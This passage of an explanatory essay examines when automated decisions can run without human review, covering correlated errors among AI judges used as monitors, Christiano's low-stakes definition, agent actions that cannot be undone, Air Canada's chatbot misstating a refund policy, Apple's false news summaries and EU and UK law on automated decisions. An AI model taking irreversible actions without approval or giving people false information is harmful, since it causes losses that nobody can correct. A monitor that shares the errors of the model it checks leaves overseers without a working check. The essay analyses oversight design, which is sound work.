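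Ahuja set each threshold using half the cases and tested it on the other half. *Commit or Abstain?* found that a 90% threshold greatly reduced Luna's wrong answers, but that choosing such a threshold requires labelled data. An operator who wants to review only uncertain items therefore still needs people to label a sample that includes items the system is sure about.

### Large losses and other people's losses

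In the million-item example, L is an average of $20. Every error could cost about $20, or 9,990 of the day's errors could cost $2 each and the other ten $18,000 each. The daily total is about the same in both cases, but the best policy may differ. Suppose those ten errors all come from a recognisable group of 10,000 items, such as unusually large invoices. If reviewers catch half the errors, reviewing an item in that group prevents an average of $9 in losses and costs about 32 cents. Anyone who applies the rule only to the whole pipeline will miss this. They may also badly underestimate L, because a small sample of errors will probably contain none of the expensive ones.

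Lonkar proves that, whatever the weights in an average quality score, a system that fails completely on one critical task can outscore a system that is mediocre on everything. In a bank statement, a missing minus sign matters more than a misspelt description, but enough correctly spelt descriptions can make up for it in the average. Lonkar therefore proposes a separate limit for each critical kind of error, which a system must meet before anyone considers its overall score.

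L also depends on whose losses the operator counts. Lijo observes that the cost of a missed error falls on "someone, often someone else". Suppose an error costs the operator $20 and a customer $80, for a total of $100. If reviewers catch half the errors, review would be worthwhile for the two of them together but not for the operator, who decides. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) includes the harm of blocking legitimate payments in its break-even formula, but multiplies their value by a "friction" factor. Setting that factor near zero removes almost all the harm to customers from the calculation. An operator therefore has good reason to publish its estimate of L and say whose losses it includes.

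### When errors fall on the same people

Ten thousand errors a day could affect 10,000 people once each, or the same few hundred people repeatedly. The total harm is the same in both cases only if the twentieth error hurts a person no more than the first. The gardener whose comment about a saw vanished would probably not mind losing one comment. But if the filter always classified their writing style as advertising, they could never take part in the forum, or in any other gardening forum that used the same filter.

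Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on one algorithm. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that it can lower the overall quality of decisions even if the shared algorithm is more accurate for each decision-maker than the alternatives. One reason is that people the algorithm misjudges don't get a second, independent evaluation. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) describes Creel and Hellman's argument that excluding the same people everywhere is unfair to them even when overall accuracy is high.

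Using different models doesn't necessarily prevent shared mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of that gap is harmless, since weak applicants should do badly everywhere, but the models also made some of the same mistakes.

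Others think the worry is overstated. Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, found that a shared algorithm selects worse applicants but gives more applicants their first choice. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that monoculture makes exclusion more likely. They point out that a single algorithm can combine many different ones and perform at least as well as each does separately. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper, so the two sides overlap. For spam, the issue matters more to a company that supplies thousands of sites than to the owner of one forum, because only the supplier can see that the same person is blocked on all of them.

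### A second model as the reviewer

A popular substitute for human review is to have a second AI model check the first. The break-even rule still applies, with a very small k, but the catch rate depends on how often the two models make mistakes on the same items.

Different AI models often make the same errors. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, even when the models came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend among 130 models.

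*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means they always err together. If two judges are each wrong 8% of the time, one will catch 92% of the other's mistakes when their errors are independent, but only about 40% when the correlation is 0.56. That is still far better than the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, and the check costs very little.

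Adding more models helps less when their errors are correlated. If n judges have an average error correlation of r, they provide about as much information as n/(1+(n−1)r) independent ones. By this formula, the three models are equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Kohli (2026) found in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* that nine models from seven families were equivalent to 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. If the models also gave the same wrong answer on each of those items, an operator who skips review whenever all nine agree would let all 51 errors through.

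The correlation between models varies widely with the task and the models compared. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average of 0.77 for forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, against 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini on its 62 tasks, though the other models it tested averaged 0.90 with one another. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), the figure for models from six labs fell from 0.43 to 0.21 when the answers were graded differently. An operator therefore needs to measure the correlation on its own items.

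Choosing a very different model as the checker can mean accepting lower accuracy. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and smaller open-weight ones, but the smaller ones were right just 66% of the time. At those rates, a small model would catch more than half of a leading model's errors but object to about a third of its correct answers. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, may offer a way to avoid this tradeoff. They compared 38 models, measuring how different their responses were by how poorly the responses compressed together, and found that less similar pairs shared fewer errors even after accounting for accuracy. The relationship was modest, so the measure is more useful for choosing which models to test than as a substitute for testing.

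### Christiano's definition of low stakes

The break-even rule covers one item at a time. In *Low stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defines low stakes for a whole series of decisions. In his definition, no small group of decisions matters much, and we care about the system's average behavior over a period far longer than it takes to gather new data and retrain it. Mistakes are then tolerable because the system can learn from them before they add up to much.

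In the formal version, the system's total shortfall compared with an ideal one should be at most a constant multiple of ρ·d·√T. Here ρ is the most that any single decision can matter, d is the number of decisions made before the system can learn from an outcome, and T is the total number of decisions. The average shortfall per decision shrinks as T grows, but the guarantee is of little use unless ρ·d, the damage possible before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake.

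Christiano defined low stakes to isolate a research problem, but the definition is also a useful test for whether a company can remove human review. Grab's matching of drivers with passengers probably passes. A poor match usually wastes a few minutes, and although an hour of poor matches would affect 300,000 trips, the company watches the results and can change the model. An AI agent that runs commands on live systems fails because one command can destroy a database. A filter that selects training data may pass on ρ and fail on d, since one bad document hardly matters but a pattern of bad choices may go unnoticed until someone has trained a model on the selected data.

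High volume can also make a pipeline fail. In the million-item example, a single $20 error matters little, but a faulty update that made every output wrong would cost $20 million a day until someone stopped the pipeline. An operator can estimate the total loss in advance by multiplying the cost of an error by the number of items the pipeline would handle before anyone noticed.

A forum's spam filter passes if staff can see what it hid and correct it. It may not pass once human review is removed entirely, because the definition assumes that someone collects data on how decisions turned out. A site that discards blatant spam unseen can't learn which of those comments were genuine, so d has no limit for those mistakes. Whether the filter passes also depends on who "we" are. A one-day hold on a student's forum account matters little to the college, but it may matter to the student if an assignment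 is due.

Christiano warns that low stakes don't make a situation safe. Even if every big change had to happen in small steps, things could "deteriorate in a thousand tiny pieces" that people don't understand. A shop's recommendation system could pass the tests for both ρ and d and still steer customers towards products they regret buying over the course of a year. A person approving each recommendation in advance would be unlikely to notice, because each one would look reasonable.

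## Whether a wrong decision can be found and undone

The loss L in the break-even rule is the loss that remains after any repair, so an operator who can undo mistakes can remove human review in more cases. An undo button makes a decision reversible only if someone notices the error and has a way to report it, and a person or a program then restores the earlier state before the harm becomes lasting.

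The decision to hide the gardener's comment about the saw passes this test if the gardener notices that the comment is missing, emails the staff and gets it restored that afternoon. If the gardener never notices, the comment stays hidden. If the site treated the comment as blatant spam and deleted it without review, staff have nothing to restore. If staff restore the comment a month later, the person who asked about the apple tree has probably already pruned the tree.

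### ArriveCAN's quarantine notices

During the pandemic, travellers to Canada entered their vaccination details in an app called ArriveCAN, which worked out whether they had to quarantine for 14 days. In October 2021 Canada's public health agency rated the effects of the app's outputs as "both reversible and brief in duration". It gave the example of the app failing to recognise a valid proof of vaccination, which a border officer would then inspect. *Erroneous quarantine notifications from ArriveCAN* (2023), by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, describes a different kind of error.

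On June 28, 2022, the border agency released a version of its app with a defect. If travellers with Apple devices saved the form partway through and finished it later, the app could record them as not exempt from quarantine. Border officers couldn't catch this, because they used a separate program that made its own assessment and didn't display the app's. They saw that the travellers were vaccinated and didn't order them to quarantine. The app then sent about 10,200 people notices to quarantine, with a threat of fines of up to $5,000.

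The recipients knew they were vaccinated, and the notices directed them to a contact page with a phone line and a form for this complaint. Yet the agency took 16 days to identify the defect, 22 to fix it and 28 to email the people affected. Since May, before this version came out, phone agents had told callers with the same complaint to ignore the notices and explain the situation when an enforcement officer called. That may have reassured the callers, but the agents were handling each complaint separately when together the complaints pointed to a fault in the app. A traveller who arrived on June 28 and obeyed the notice would have finished quarantine two days before the agency found the defect.

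Fixing the app didn't correct the records it had already created. The agency refused to correct them, arguing that the border measures had ended and that it no longer used the data. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada objected that other government bodies might still rely on the records, for instance to issue fines. On May 30, 2023, more than ten months after fixing the app, the agency reported that it had corrected the records.

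The border officer could correct the error in the 2021 assessment, but not one that didn't appear on the officer's screen. An operator who wants to call a system reversible therefore has to identify who would notice each likely error.

### Which errors produce complaints

ArriveCAN's errors were false positives, and the agency found the defect through complaints. The agency said monitoring the totals would probably have missed the problem, which affected only 0.5% of submissions, and the commissioner's office accepted this. If the defect had instead told unvaccinated travellers they were exempt, few would have complained.

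A false positive usually takes something away from a particular person who knows the facts of their own case, but the person who knows about a false negative often gains from it. A fraudster whose payment goes through won't report it, and the victim may not learn of the payment for weeks, if ever.

Finding a wrong decision depends on somebody knowing both the decision and the right answer, and having a reason to speak up. A false negative can therefore be easy to find, as when a filter misses spam that every reader of a forum can see. False positives can be harder to find. If a filter wrongly removes a comment without notice, even its author may not find out, and an applicant whom a program rejects may know about the rejection but not that it was a mistake.

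An operator who relies on complaints can also adjust the system in the wrong direction. If nearly all complaints are about false positives, raising the threshold for flagging will reduce complaints every time, and the operator may take this as improvement while the system misses more and more of the cases it should flag.

### The effective loss of an error

Let d be the discovery rate, the share of errors that someone notices after they have taken effect. A discovered error does harm a per day for the t days until repair, plus the cost r of the repair itself. An error that nobody discovers costs P. The average loss per error, or effective loss, is then:

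L = d(a·t + r) + (1−d)P

Suppose an error does $1 of harm a day, takes three days to repair at a cost of $2, and costs $200 if nobody ever finds it. A discovered error then costs $5, made up of $3 in harm and $2 in repairs. L is $24.50 if people discover 90% of errors and $102.50 if they discover 50%. In the earlier example, where reviewers caught half the errors, review was worth paying for when L was above about $64. The operator should therefore remove review at the 90% discovery rate and keep it at 50%, even though the system makes the same errors and staff can undo them equally well in both cases. Keeping review and removing it cost the same at a discovery rate of about 70%.

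Reviewers who catch only 5% of errors would break even only if each error cost about $640. That is more than an error costs even if nobody finds it, so these reviewers aren't worth their wages at any discovery rate, and the pipeline may not be worth running either.

Faster repair lowers L only slightly in this example. At a discovery rate of 50%, making every repair instant and free would lower L from $102.50 to $100, while raising the discovery rate to 90% would lower L to $24.50. Speed matters more when harm builds up quickly. If an error did $50 of harm a day, L would be about $157 even at a discovery rate of 90%.

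The formula is optimistic because it counts every noticed error as repaired. Suppose people notice 90% of errors, 80% of those reach someone who can act, and staff repair 90% of those. Staff then repair only about 65% of all errors, and L is about $74. An operator who considered only the 90% detection rate would have removed review when keeping it was cheaper.

Averaging the discovery rates for the two kinds of error can be equally misleading. If false positives and false negatives are equally common, an overall discovery rate of 50% could mean 90% for false positives and 10% for false negatives. The effective loss would then be $24.50 per false positive and $180.50 per false negative. If the system wrongly decides 1% of the items it blocks and 1% of those it lets through, people should check only the items it lets through. Discourse does nearly the opposite. Its staff queue consists mainly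 of posts that the filter caught, whose authors already have a reason to complain.

An operator can easily overestimate d, the share of errors that people find. Complaints show how many errors people found, but calculating d also requires knowing how many they missed.

### Canada's directive

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a federal rule, links reversibility to human review. It applies to systems that make or support administrative decisions, meaning those that affect people's legal rights, privileges or interests. According to the Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, this includes software that estimates whether a transaction is fraudulent but not email spam filters. Departments place each system at one of four levels.

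| Level | Typical effects of a decision | Who may make it | Share of maximum risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Reversible and brief | The system alone | 0–25% |
| II | Likely reversible and short-term | The system alone | 26–50% |
| III | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | A person makes the final decision | 51–75% |
| IV | Irreversible and perpetual | A person makes the final decision | 76–100% |

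The descriptions of effects and the rules on who may decide come from the 2024 text. That November, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed keeping the division between Levels II and III but requiring more of systems that decide alone. People would have to take part in quality assurance and be able to override decisions. At every level, departments would have to record complaints, unexpected effects and overrides, and use them to correct problems. Ways to challenge a decision would have to be "timely, effective, and easy to access". These additions are an improvement because they address finding errors and repairing them in time. The 2024 descriptions of the levels mention only how reversible and long-lasting the effects are.

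The scores in the table come from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire that departments must complete and publish. As of May 2026 it has 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points, so Level I ends at about 42 points and Level II at about 84. Another 41 questions cover mitigation, such as consultation, audit trails and privacy safeguards. A department that gets at least 80% of the mitigation points can deduct 15% from its risk score.

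### How an irreversible decision can score Level II

Only one of the 65 questions in Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool is about reversibility. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) lists four possible answers to that question, from "reversible" to "irreversible", and a separate question about how long the effects could last. Because the tool adds up the points, low scores elsewhere can make up for an irreversible decision.

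The 20 questions on impact are worth at most 52 points, or 31% of the total. A department could give the worst answer to every one of them, including irreversible effects and very high impact on people's rights and health, and its system could still be at Level II. The system could score another 32 points on the rest of the questionnaire before a person had to make the final decision. It would probably score well above zero there, since the questions about data are worth up to 55 points and decisions about people usually involve personal information. Still, a system with fairly simple technology and well-managed data could stay within the 32 points.

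The deduction for mitigation can move a system to a lower risk level. For example, a risk score of 99 is 59% of the maximum, which is Level III, but the deduction reduces it to about 84, just inside Level II. Some mitigation makes errors easier to find and repair, but a department can earn part of the deduction by consulting its legal services or the public, which wouldn't restore a benefit that someone lost by mistake.

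Departments using the tool must also choose the option with the lowest score when they don't know the answer to a question. A department that doesn't know whether it could reverse a decision would therefore select "reversible" and get the lowest score for that question. The World Privacy Forum (2024), a non-profit research group, warns more generally that errors in such scores, or misinterpretation of them, can create new risks.

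Both problems have simple solutions. An irreversible decision with serious effects could require human review whatever its total score, much as Lonkar proposed separate limits for critical errors in financial documents. When a department doesn't know the answer to a question, that question could get the highest score, which would give the department a reason to find out.

### An unemployment benefit model at Level I

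Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* shows how the department applied the tool to a system that is almost fully automated. When new information arrives about a claim for Employment Insurance, Canada's unemployment benefit, officers may have to recalculate the payment. About 300,000 such cases arise each year, and the number rose above 1.7 million during the pandemic. The department trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict whether each recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it the same. The programme can close the cases where the model predicts no change, so officers can work on the others.

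The department calls this partial automation because the model helps sort a backlog. But for a claimant whose case the programme closes, the prediction has much the same effect as a decision. No officer does the recalculation unless the case is picked for a random spot check or the claimant asks about it.

The system scored 30 points under an older version of the questionnaire, which put it at Level I. Questions about data contributed 18 of those points. The department answered that the effects of a decision were "reversible" and most likely brief, and each answer added one point. Asked to explain these two answers, it gave a paragraph about reducing the backlog and letting officers concentrate on important cases. It gave the same paragraph in answer to five other questions, and the paragraph doesn't mention how anyone would find or correct an error.

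According to the department, the worst case is a false negative, in which the model predicts no change for someone who is owed a higher benefit. The claimant may have no reason to suspect the error. The model works on terminated or dormant claims, which people are unlikely to watch closely. Level I didn't require the department to notify claimants that it used an automated system, and the model can't produce reasons for its predictions.

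Reporting and repair look much better. An officer does the recalculation whenever a claimant inquires, the department has a process for challenging decisions, and staff can override the model. A late payment would make up for most of the loss for many people, though someone who needed the money for rent could still suffer lasting harm.

The department reports that the model is 90% accurate at spotting claims whose benefit stays the same. This could mean that the model recognises 90% of the unchanged claims, or that 90% of the claims it labels unchanged really are. On the second reading, 10,000 of every 100,000 closed cases would be wrong, though some of those errors would be overpayments. The assessment omits how many closed cases agents check and how many of those turn out to be underpayments. Without these figures, nobody can estimate d, and the case for closing these claims without review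 is incomplete.

Faster decisions are a good argument for using the model anyway, though they don't make its errors any easier to reverse. Many of these claimants would otherwise face a long wait in the backlog, and those whose benefit is predicted to rise may get their money sooner.

Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* has a similar weakness. It covers an AI assistant for staff who resolve government employees' pay problems. The department rated the effects of decisions as brief and "likely reversible" because staff can amend an incorrect transaction. But it intends the assistant for cases that are already more than 365 days old. If amendments faced a similar backlog, an underpaid employee could wait a year for the missing money. However, a person still decides every case, even though the system's Level II score would allow it to decide alone.

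### Irreversible actions by AI agents

An AI agent can take many different actions in one task, so its operator can't assess reversibility once for the whole system. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examined 998,481 tool calls (individual actions such as running code or sending a message) made by agents that other companies and developers had built on Anthropic's models. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

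This estimate is useful but rough. Claude classified each call from its context and couldn't tell whether an action was real or part of a test. Almost half the calls came from software engineering, where people can often restore an earlier version. The sample dates from late 2025 and early 2026, and agents have taken on more work since then.

Even if few actions are irreversible, a large share of tasks can include one. If each action had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a task with 100 actions would have about a 55% chance of including at least one. But irreversible actions probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so many coding tasks would include none, while an agent that answers customers would take one every few minutes.

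The other 99.2% aren't necessarily safe, because the classification doesn't show whether anyone would notice a mistake. A programmer can easily undo a one-line code change, but only after finding out that it is wrong, and by then the company may have been charging customers the wrong price for a month. On the other hand, most emails to customers do no harm even though nobody can unsend them.

Agents also work for longer without anyone watching. In Claude Code, the longest uninterrupted stretches (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, although the median was about 45 seconds. An agent that makes a mistake in the first minute can spend the rest of the time building on it, and reversing the mistake then means undoing everything that depends on it.

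How to undo an agent's action depends on what it changed. For files, a system can save a copy before each change and restore it later. The copy protects the files only if the agent can't delete it too, and restoring it may discard good work done since. Restoring files doesn't recall an email or reverse a payment. An email program can hold a message for a minute, but the sender can cancel it only if they notice the mistake in that time. A shop can refund a payment, but the refund doesn't compensate a customer whose rent payment failed in the meantime.

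Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code let it run without approval more often than new users did, but also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. It concludes that people don't need to approve every action as long as they can intervene when it matters. That is reasonable for changes to a file that has a backup, but an email to 10,000 customers can't be recalled, so a person would have to intervene before the agent sends it.

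An agent could therefore take reversible actions alone and ask before taking irreversible ones. At Anthropic's rate, it would ask about eight times in every thousand actions. In the company's experiment, testers caught fewer planted commands as the prompts piled up, so a few prompts might get more attention than hundreds of routine ones. But irreversible actions can be hard to recognise beforehand, since a script that someone else wrote could do almost anything. An agent that can't tell should treat the action as irreversible, which is the opposite of how Canada's tool scores an unknown answer.

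## What people do with the output

An output does no harm until a person or another program acts on it, so the harm from an error depends on the user as well as the system. Suppose the gardening forum's filter marks 100 members as likely spammers and is wrong about 20 of them. The harm to those 20 depends partly on what the forum does with the list.

| Use of the list | What happens to the 20 genuine members |
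|---|---|
| A moderator reads their posts first | Nothing, though the moderator wastes a few minutes |
| The forum hides their next comment | Each loses a comment until someone restores it |
| The forum closes their accounts | Each loses their membership |
| Other forums import the list and block everyone on it | Each loses access to forums that never looked at their posts |

Downstream reliance means that people or other systems act on an output, often without checking it. The list is equally accurate in every row. An operator might decide that nobody needs to check it because a moderator only uses it to choose what to read first. That reason does not justify allowing the other three uses, and the operator may not know about the last one.

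### How an output loses its caveats

Suppose a post scores 31 points, just over the forum's spam threshold of 30. The forum's database stores only a "yes", so the post looks the same as one that scored 90. If the forum later shares its list, the administrator of another forum sees a column headed "spammer" without seeing the threshold or knowing that nobody read the posts.

Each of these steps is reasonable, since few people want a page of notes with every entry. But an administrator who would have hesitated over "31 points, unread" will probably act on "spammer". The administrator may also assume that someone checked the list before sharing it, while the forum staff who made it assume that whoever uses it will check. Both can then remove human review because each believes the other still does it.

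The loss L in the break-even rule therefore depends on how much people rely on the output. If n people receive a wrong output, a share q of them act on it without checking, and each of those loses A, then L is n·q·A. If a wrong answer reaches 1,000 people and each person who acts on it without checking loses $100, the total loss is $5,000 when q is 5% and $50,000 when q is 50%. An operator can usually count n and estimate A, but q depends on what people believe about the output, which may be very different from what the operator believes about it.

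### Air Canada's refund advice

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on November 11, 2022. That day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, discounts for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the airline didn't accept applications after the trip.

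According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Moffatt then bought two tickets for a total of $1,630.36 and applied for the discount within a week. They had also phoned the airline to ask how big the discount would be, and an employee quoted a fare of about $380 each way. Nothing suggests that the employee mentioned when to apply. The following February, Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. An employee admitted that the answer contained "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot, but the two sides couldn't agree on a refund.

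Air Canada argued that the correct policy was on another page of its site, which the chatbot had linked to. Moffatt had taken the chatbot's reply as the airline's answer, and the tribunal sided with him. Under the law of negligent misrepresentation, a customer has to show that they reasonably relied on the false statement, and the tribunal found that Moffatt had no reason to think one part of the site was less accurate than another. The airline hadn't explained why customers should have to double-check its own information. It also argued that it wasn't liable for what its agents or representatives, including a chatbot, told people. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". Air Canada had to pay $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

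The tribunal handles small claims in British Columbia, and its decisions don't bind other courts. But the case is a good test of what counts as low stakes. Dinstein and Kim, the privacy writers quoted earlier, saw no need for a human in the loop when a chatbot tells customers where to find a form. Air Canada's chatbot did tell Moffatt which form to use, but what it said about when to use the form cost the airline money. An operator who classified the chatbot by its general purpose would have missed the difference between those two kinds of answer.

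The airline noted the error about three months after the conversation, and only because Moffatt had kept a screenshot and persisted. A customer who got the same answer but gave up after the first refusal would have lost a similar amount, and the airline would not have counted the error.

### Apple's false headlines

In December 2024, some iPhone users got an alert with the BBC's logo falsely reporting that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. Apple's software had written the alert by summarising the BBC's notifications. SAN's *Apple pulling new AI news summary feature after series of false headlines* reports that another summary named the winner of the world darts championship hours before the competition began. Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about language models, mentions a New York Times headline about an arrest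 warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu, which the software shortened to "Netanyahu arrested", leaving out the warrant.

Apple seems to have considered its AI summaries a convenience. They were optional and available only on the latest iPhones, according to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*. The BBC complained in December, and Apple didn't respond until January, when it promised an update to make the role of AI clearer. After more criticism, it suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps. It kept them for other apps, in italics, and The Decoder's *Apple pauses AI-generated news summaries after serious accuracy issues surface* reports that it added a warning about possible mistakes.

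Someone who glances at an alert on a locked phone may never open the article, so the alert may be all they read of the story. People also use the logo to decide whom to trust, and here it pointed them to the wrong organisation. Any readers who believed the alert were relying on the BBC's editors, who had never seen it. Apple's errors therefore harmed the BBC too, which is a reason to doubt that Apple would have fully considered that harm when deciding whether to release the feature.

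Keeping the summaries for other apps is easier to defend. Someone who gets a garbled summary of a friend's message knows the friend and will probably open the message before acting on it.

Willison concludes that nobody should leave headline summaries to a language model without human review. Willison also understands that a small model on each phone wrote these summaries, so no editor could have read them all first. A news alert is already a short summary, normally written by a journalist. The feature replaced that checked text with unchecked text to save the reader a few words. When a pipeline adds so little, its operator doesn't need a precise estimate of the harm to conclude that it shouldn't run.

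### When the law treats a score as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the example of an automatic refusal of an online credit application. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

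Hiding a comment about a saw is very unlikely to count as significant. The case is harder when one company produces a score and another acts on it. The producer can argue that it only supplies information, and the company using the score can argue that its own staff made the decision. If both arguments succeeded, nobody would have made a solely automated decision, even if the score determined every outcome.

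The EU's top court, the Court of Justice, considered this arrangement in December 2023 in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving such a score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA for details. SCHUFA disclosed the score and a general description of its method, but withheld the weights as a trade secret and argued that the lender had made the decision.

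The court reasoned that "decision" is a broad term that can include calculating a score. The calculation was automated, and the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all consumer loan applications. The score therefore had a significant effect on the applicant even though another company sent the refusal. The court also said that a narrower reading would leave a gap in the law, because the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated, and the agency, which could, would have no duty to. It concluded that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

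The legal position of a company that produces credit scores depends on how its customers use them. A notice that a score is "for information only" doesn't help if lenders refuse nearly everyone with a low one. To stay outside Article 22 of the GDPR, the producer needs to know how much weight its customers give the score, and may have to change how they use it.

The ruling doesn't specify how strong the influence has to be. High agreement between scores and outcomes may also occur because a lender's staff examine each file carefully and reach the same conclusions. But an applicant can't tell from outside whether this examination happens, so it makes sense to expect the companies to show that it does. European data protection authorities had already advised in 2018 that human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the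 relevant data.

In February 2025, in a case about the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the same court held that people can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that produced their score. A phone company had refused the applicant a contract for €10 a month, which it probably saw as a very low-stakes decision.

### Britain's looser rules

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but replaced it on February 5, 2026, with four new articles, 22A to 22D. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, organisations may generally make significant decisions by automated means if they give people information about the decisions and let them make representations, get a person to intervene, and contest the outcome.

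Decisions that use sensitive information, such as health or ethnicity, still face stricter limits. They require explicit consent, or a contractual or legal basis together with a substantial public interest. Organisations also can't make significant, solely automated decisions on the basis of "recognised legitimate interests", a list of approved purposes for which they don't have to weigh their interests against the person's.

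The reform moves most of the protection from before the decision to after it. A British lender can refuse a loan without anyone reading the application, as long as the applicant can reach a person afterwards. This helps with errors the applicant can recognise, such as a debt that belongs to someone else with the same name. It is less useful when the applicant knows only that the score was low.

The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, but the Act doesn't otherwise define "meaningful". With Parliament's approval, ministers can decide which kinds of case do or don't have meaningful human involvement, and which effects count as similarly significant. They could declare a type of review meaningful without evidence that the reviewers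 catch errors.

For the intelligence services, the Act uses a much weaker test. A decision is entirely automated only if the process offers no opportunity for a person to "accept, reject or influence" it. A system that gives an operator ten seconds to veto its choice would not count as entirely automated, even if the operator never looked. The police rules are closer to the general ones, but they let forces withhold the usual safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, provided a person meaningfully reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable.

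*Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), draft guidance from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, covers how to judge whether a decision is significant and whether it is solely automated. The ICO published it for consultation on March 31, 2026, and planned to keep its previous guidance available until the new version was final. The guidance will also feed into a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. An operator who redesigns a process around the draft's definitions will probably need to check them again.

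### The EU's unfinished reform

The European Commission proposed its own changes to Article 22 in November 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups that opposes much of the package, argues that the proposal would change Article 22 from prohibiting automated decisions, with limited exceptions, to permitting them under certain conditions. It would also make the exception for contracts easier to use, because a company could call an automated decision necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. On that reading, a lender could claim the exception even if it had enough loan officers to make the decisions.

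The member states appear to have resisted changes to the structure of Article 22. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed a compromise text from the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, because it seemed to have dropped those changes. The Council agreed its negotiating position on October 21, 2026. White's summary, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, covers personal data, AI training and cookies but doesn't mention Article 22. This is consistent with the governments having left the article unchanged, though a news summary is weak evidence about the details of a legal text.

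None of this is law yet. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position and that the European Parliament is expected to settle its own in February. The institutions can begin negotiating only after that, and every line could still change, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). For now, Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling still apply in the EU.

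### A right to a human decision

The idea behind these rules is that a person should make some decisions, even if a machine would make fewer mistakes. A person can listen to an explanation that the form had no place for, be persuaded, and recognise when a rule makes no sense in a particular case. Many people feel they are treated as a row in a table when a program refuses them a loan or a benefit, and better accuracy wouldn't remove that complaint.

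In 1992, explaining a draft of the rule that later became Article 22, the European Commission warned that a computer's result looks objective and that a human decision-maker may give it too much weight. This is a strange reason to require a human decision-maker, since that person may defer to the computer. It is a better reason for a right to a decision by someone who has actually considered the case, which is much harder to guarantee than a person's signature.

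Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argues against a general right of this kind in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). Huq examines four possible grounds for it: accuracy across the population, people's interest in taking part and getting reasons, the demand that the state reason about people as individuals, and harm to others. Huq thinks none of them justifies a general right. Huq would instead address most concerns about due process, privacy and discrimination through an enforceable right to "a well-calibrated machine decision".

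The evidence on catch rates supports Huq on accuracy. On participation, automation has to be compared with the officials people would actually get. A clerk who approves a recommendation in three seconds doesn't give anyone a hearing, and having a tired person make the decision doesn't mean the case received individual consideration.

Calibration is a weaker substitute for being heard, because it is a property of many decisions together and one person can't tell from their own refusal whether the system is calibrated. A system's stated error rate can also be accurate even when its decision about that person is wrong. The ArriveCAN app was right about 99.5% of submissions, but the vaccinated travellers it told to quarantine still needed someone who could look at their proof of vaccination and correct the record.

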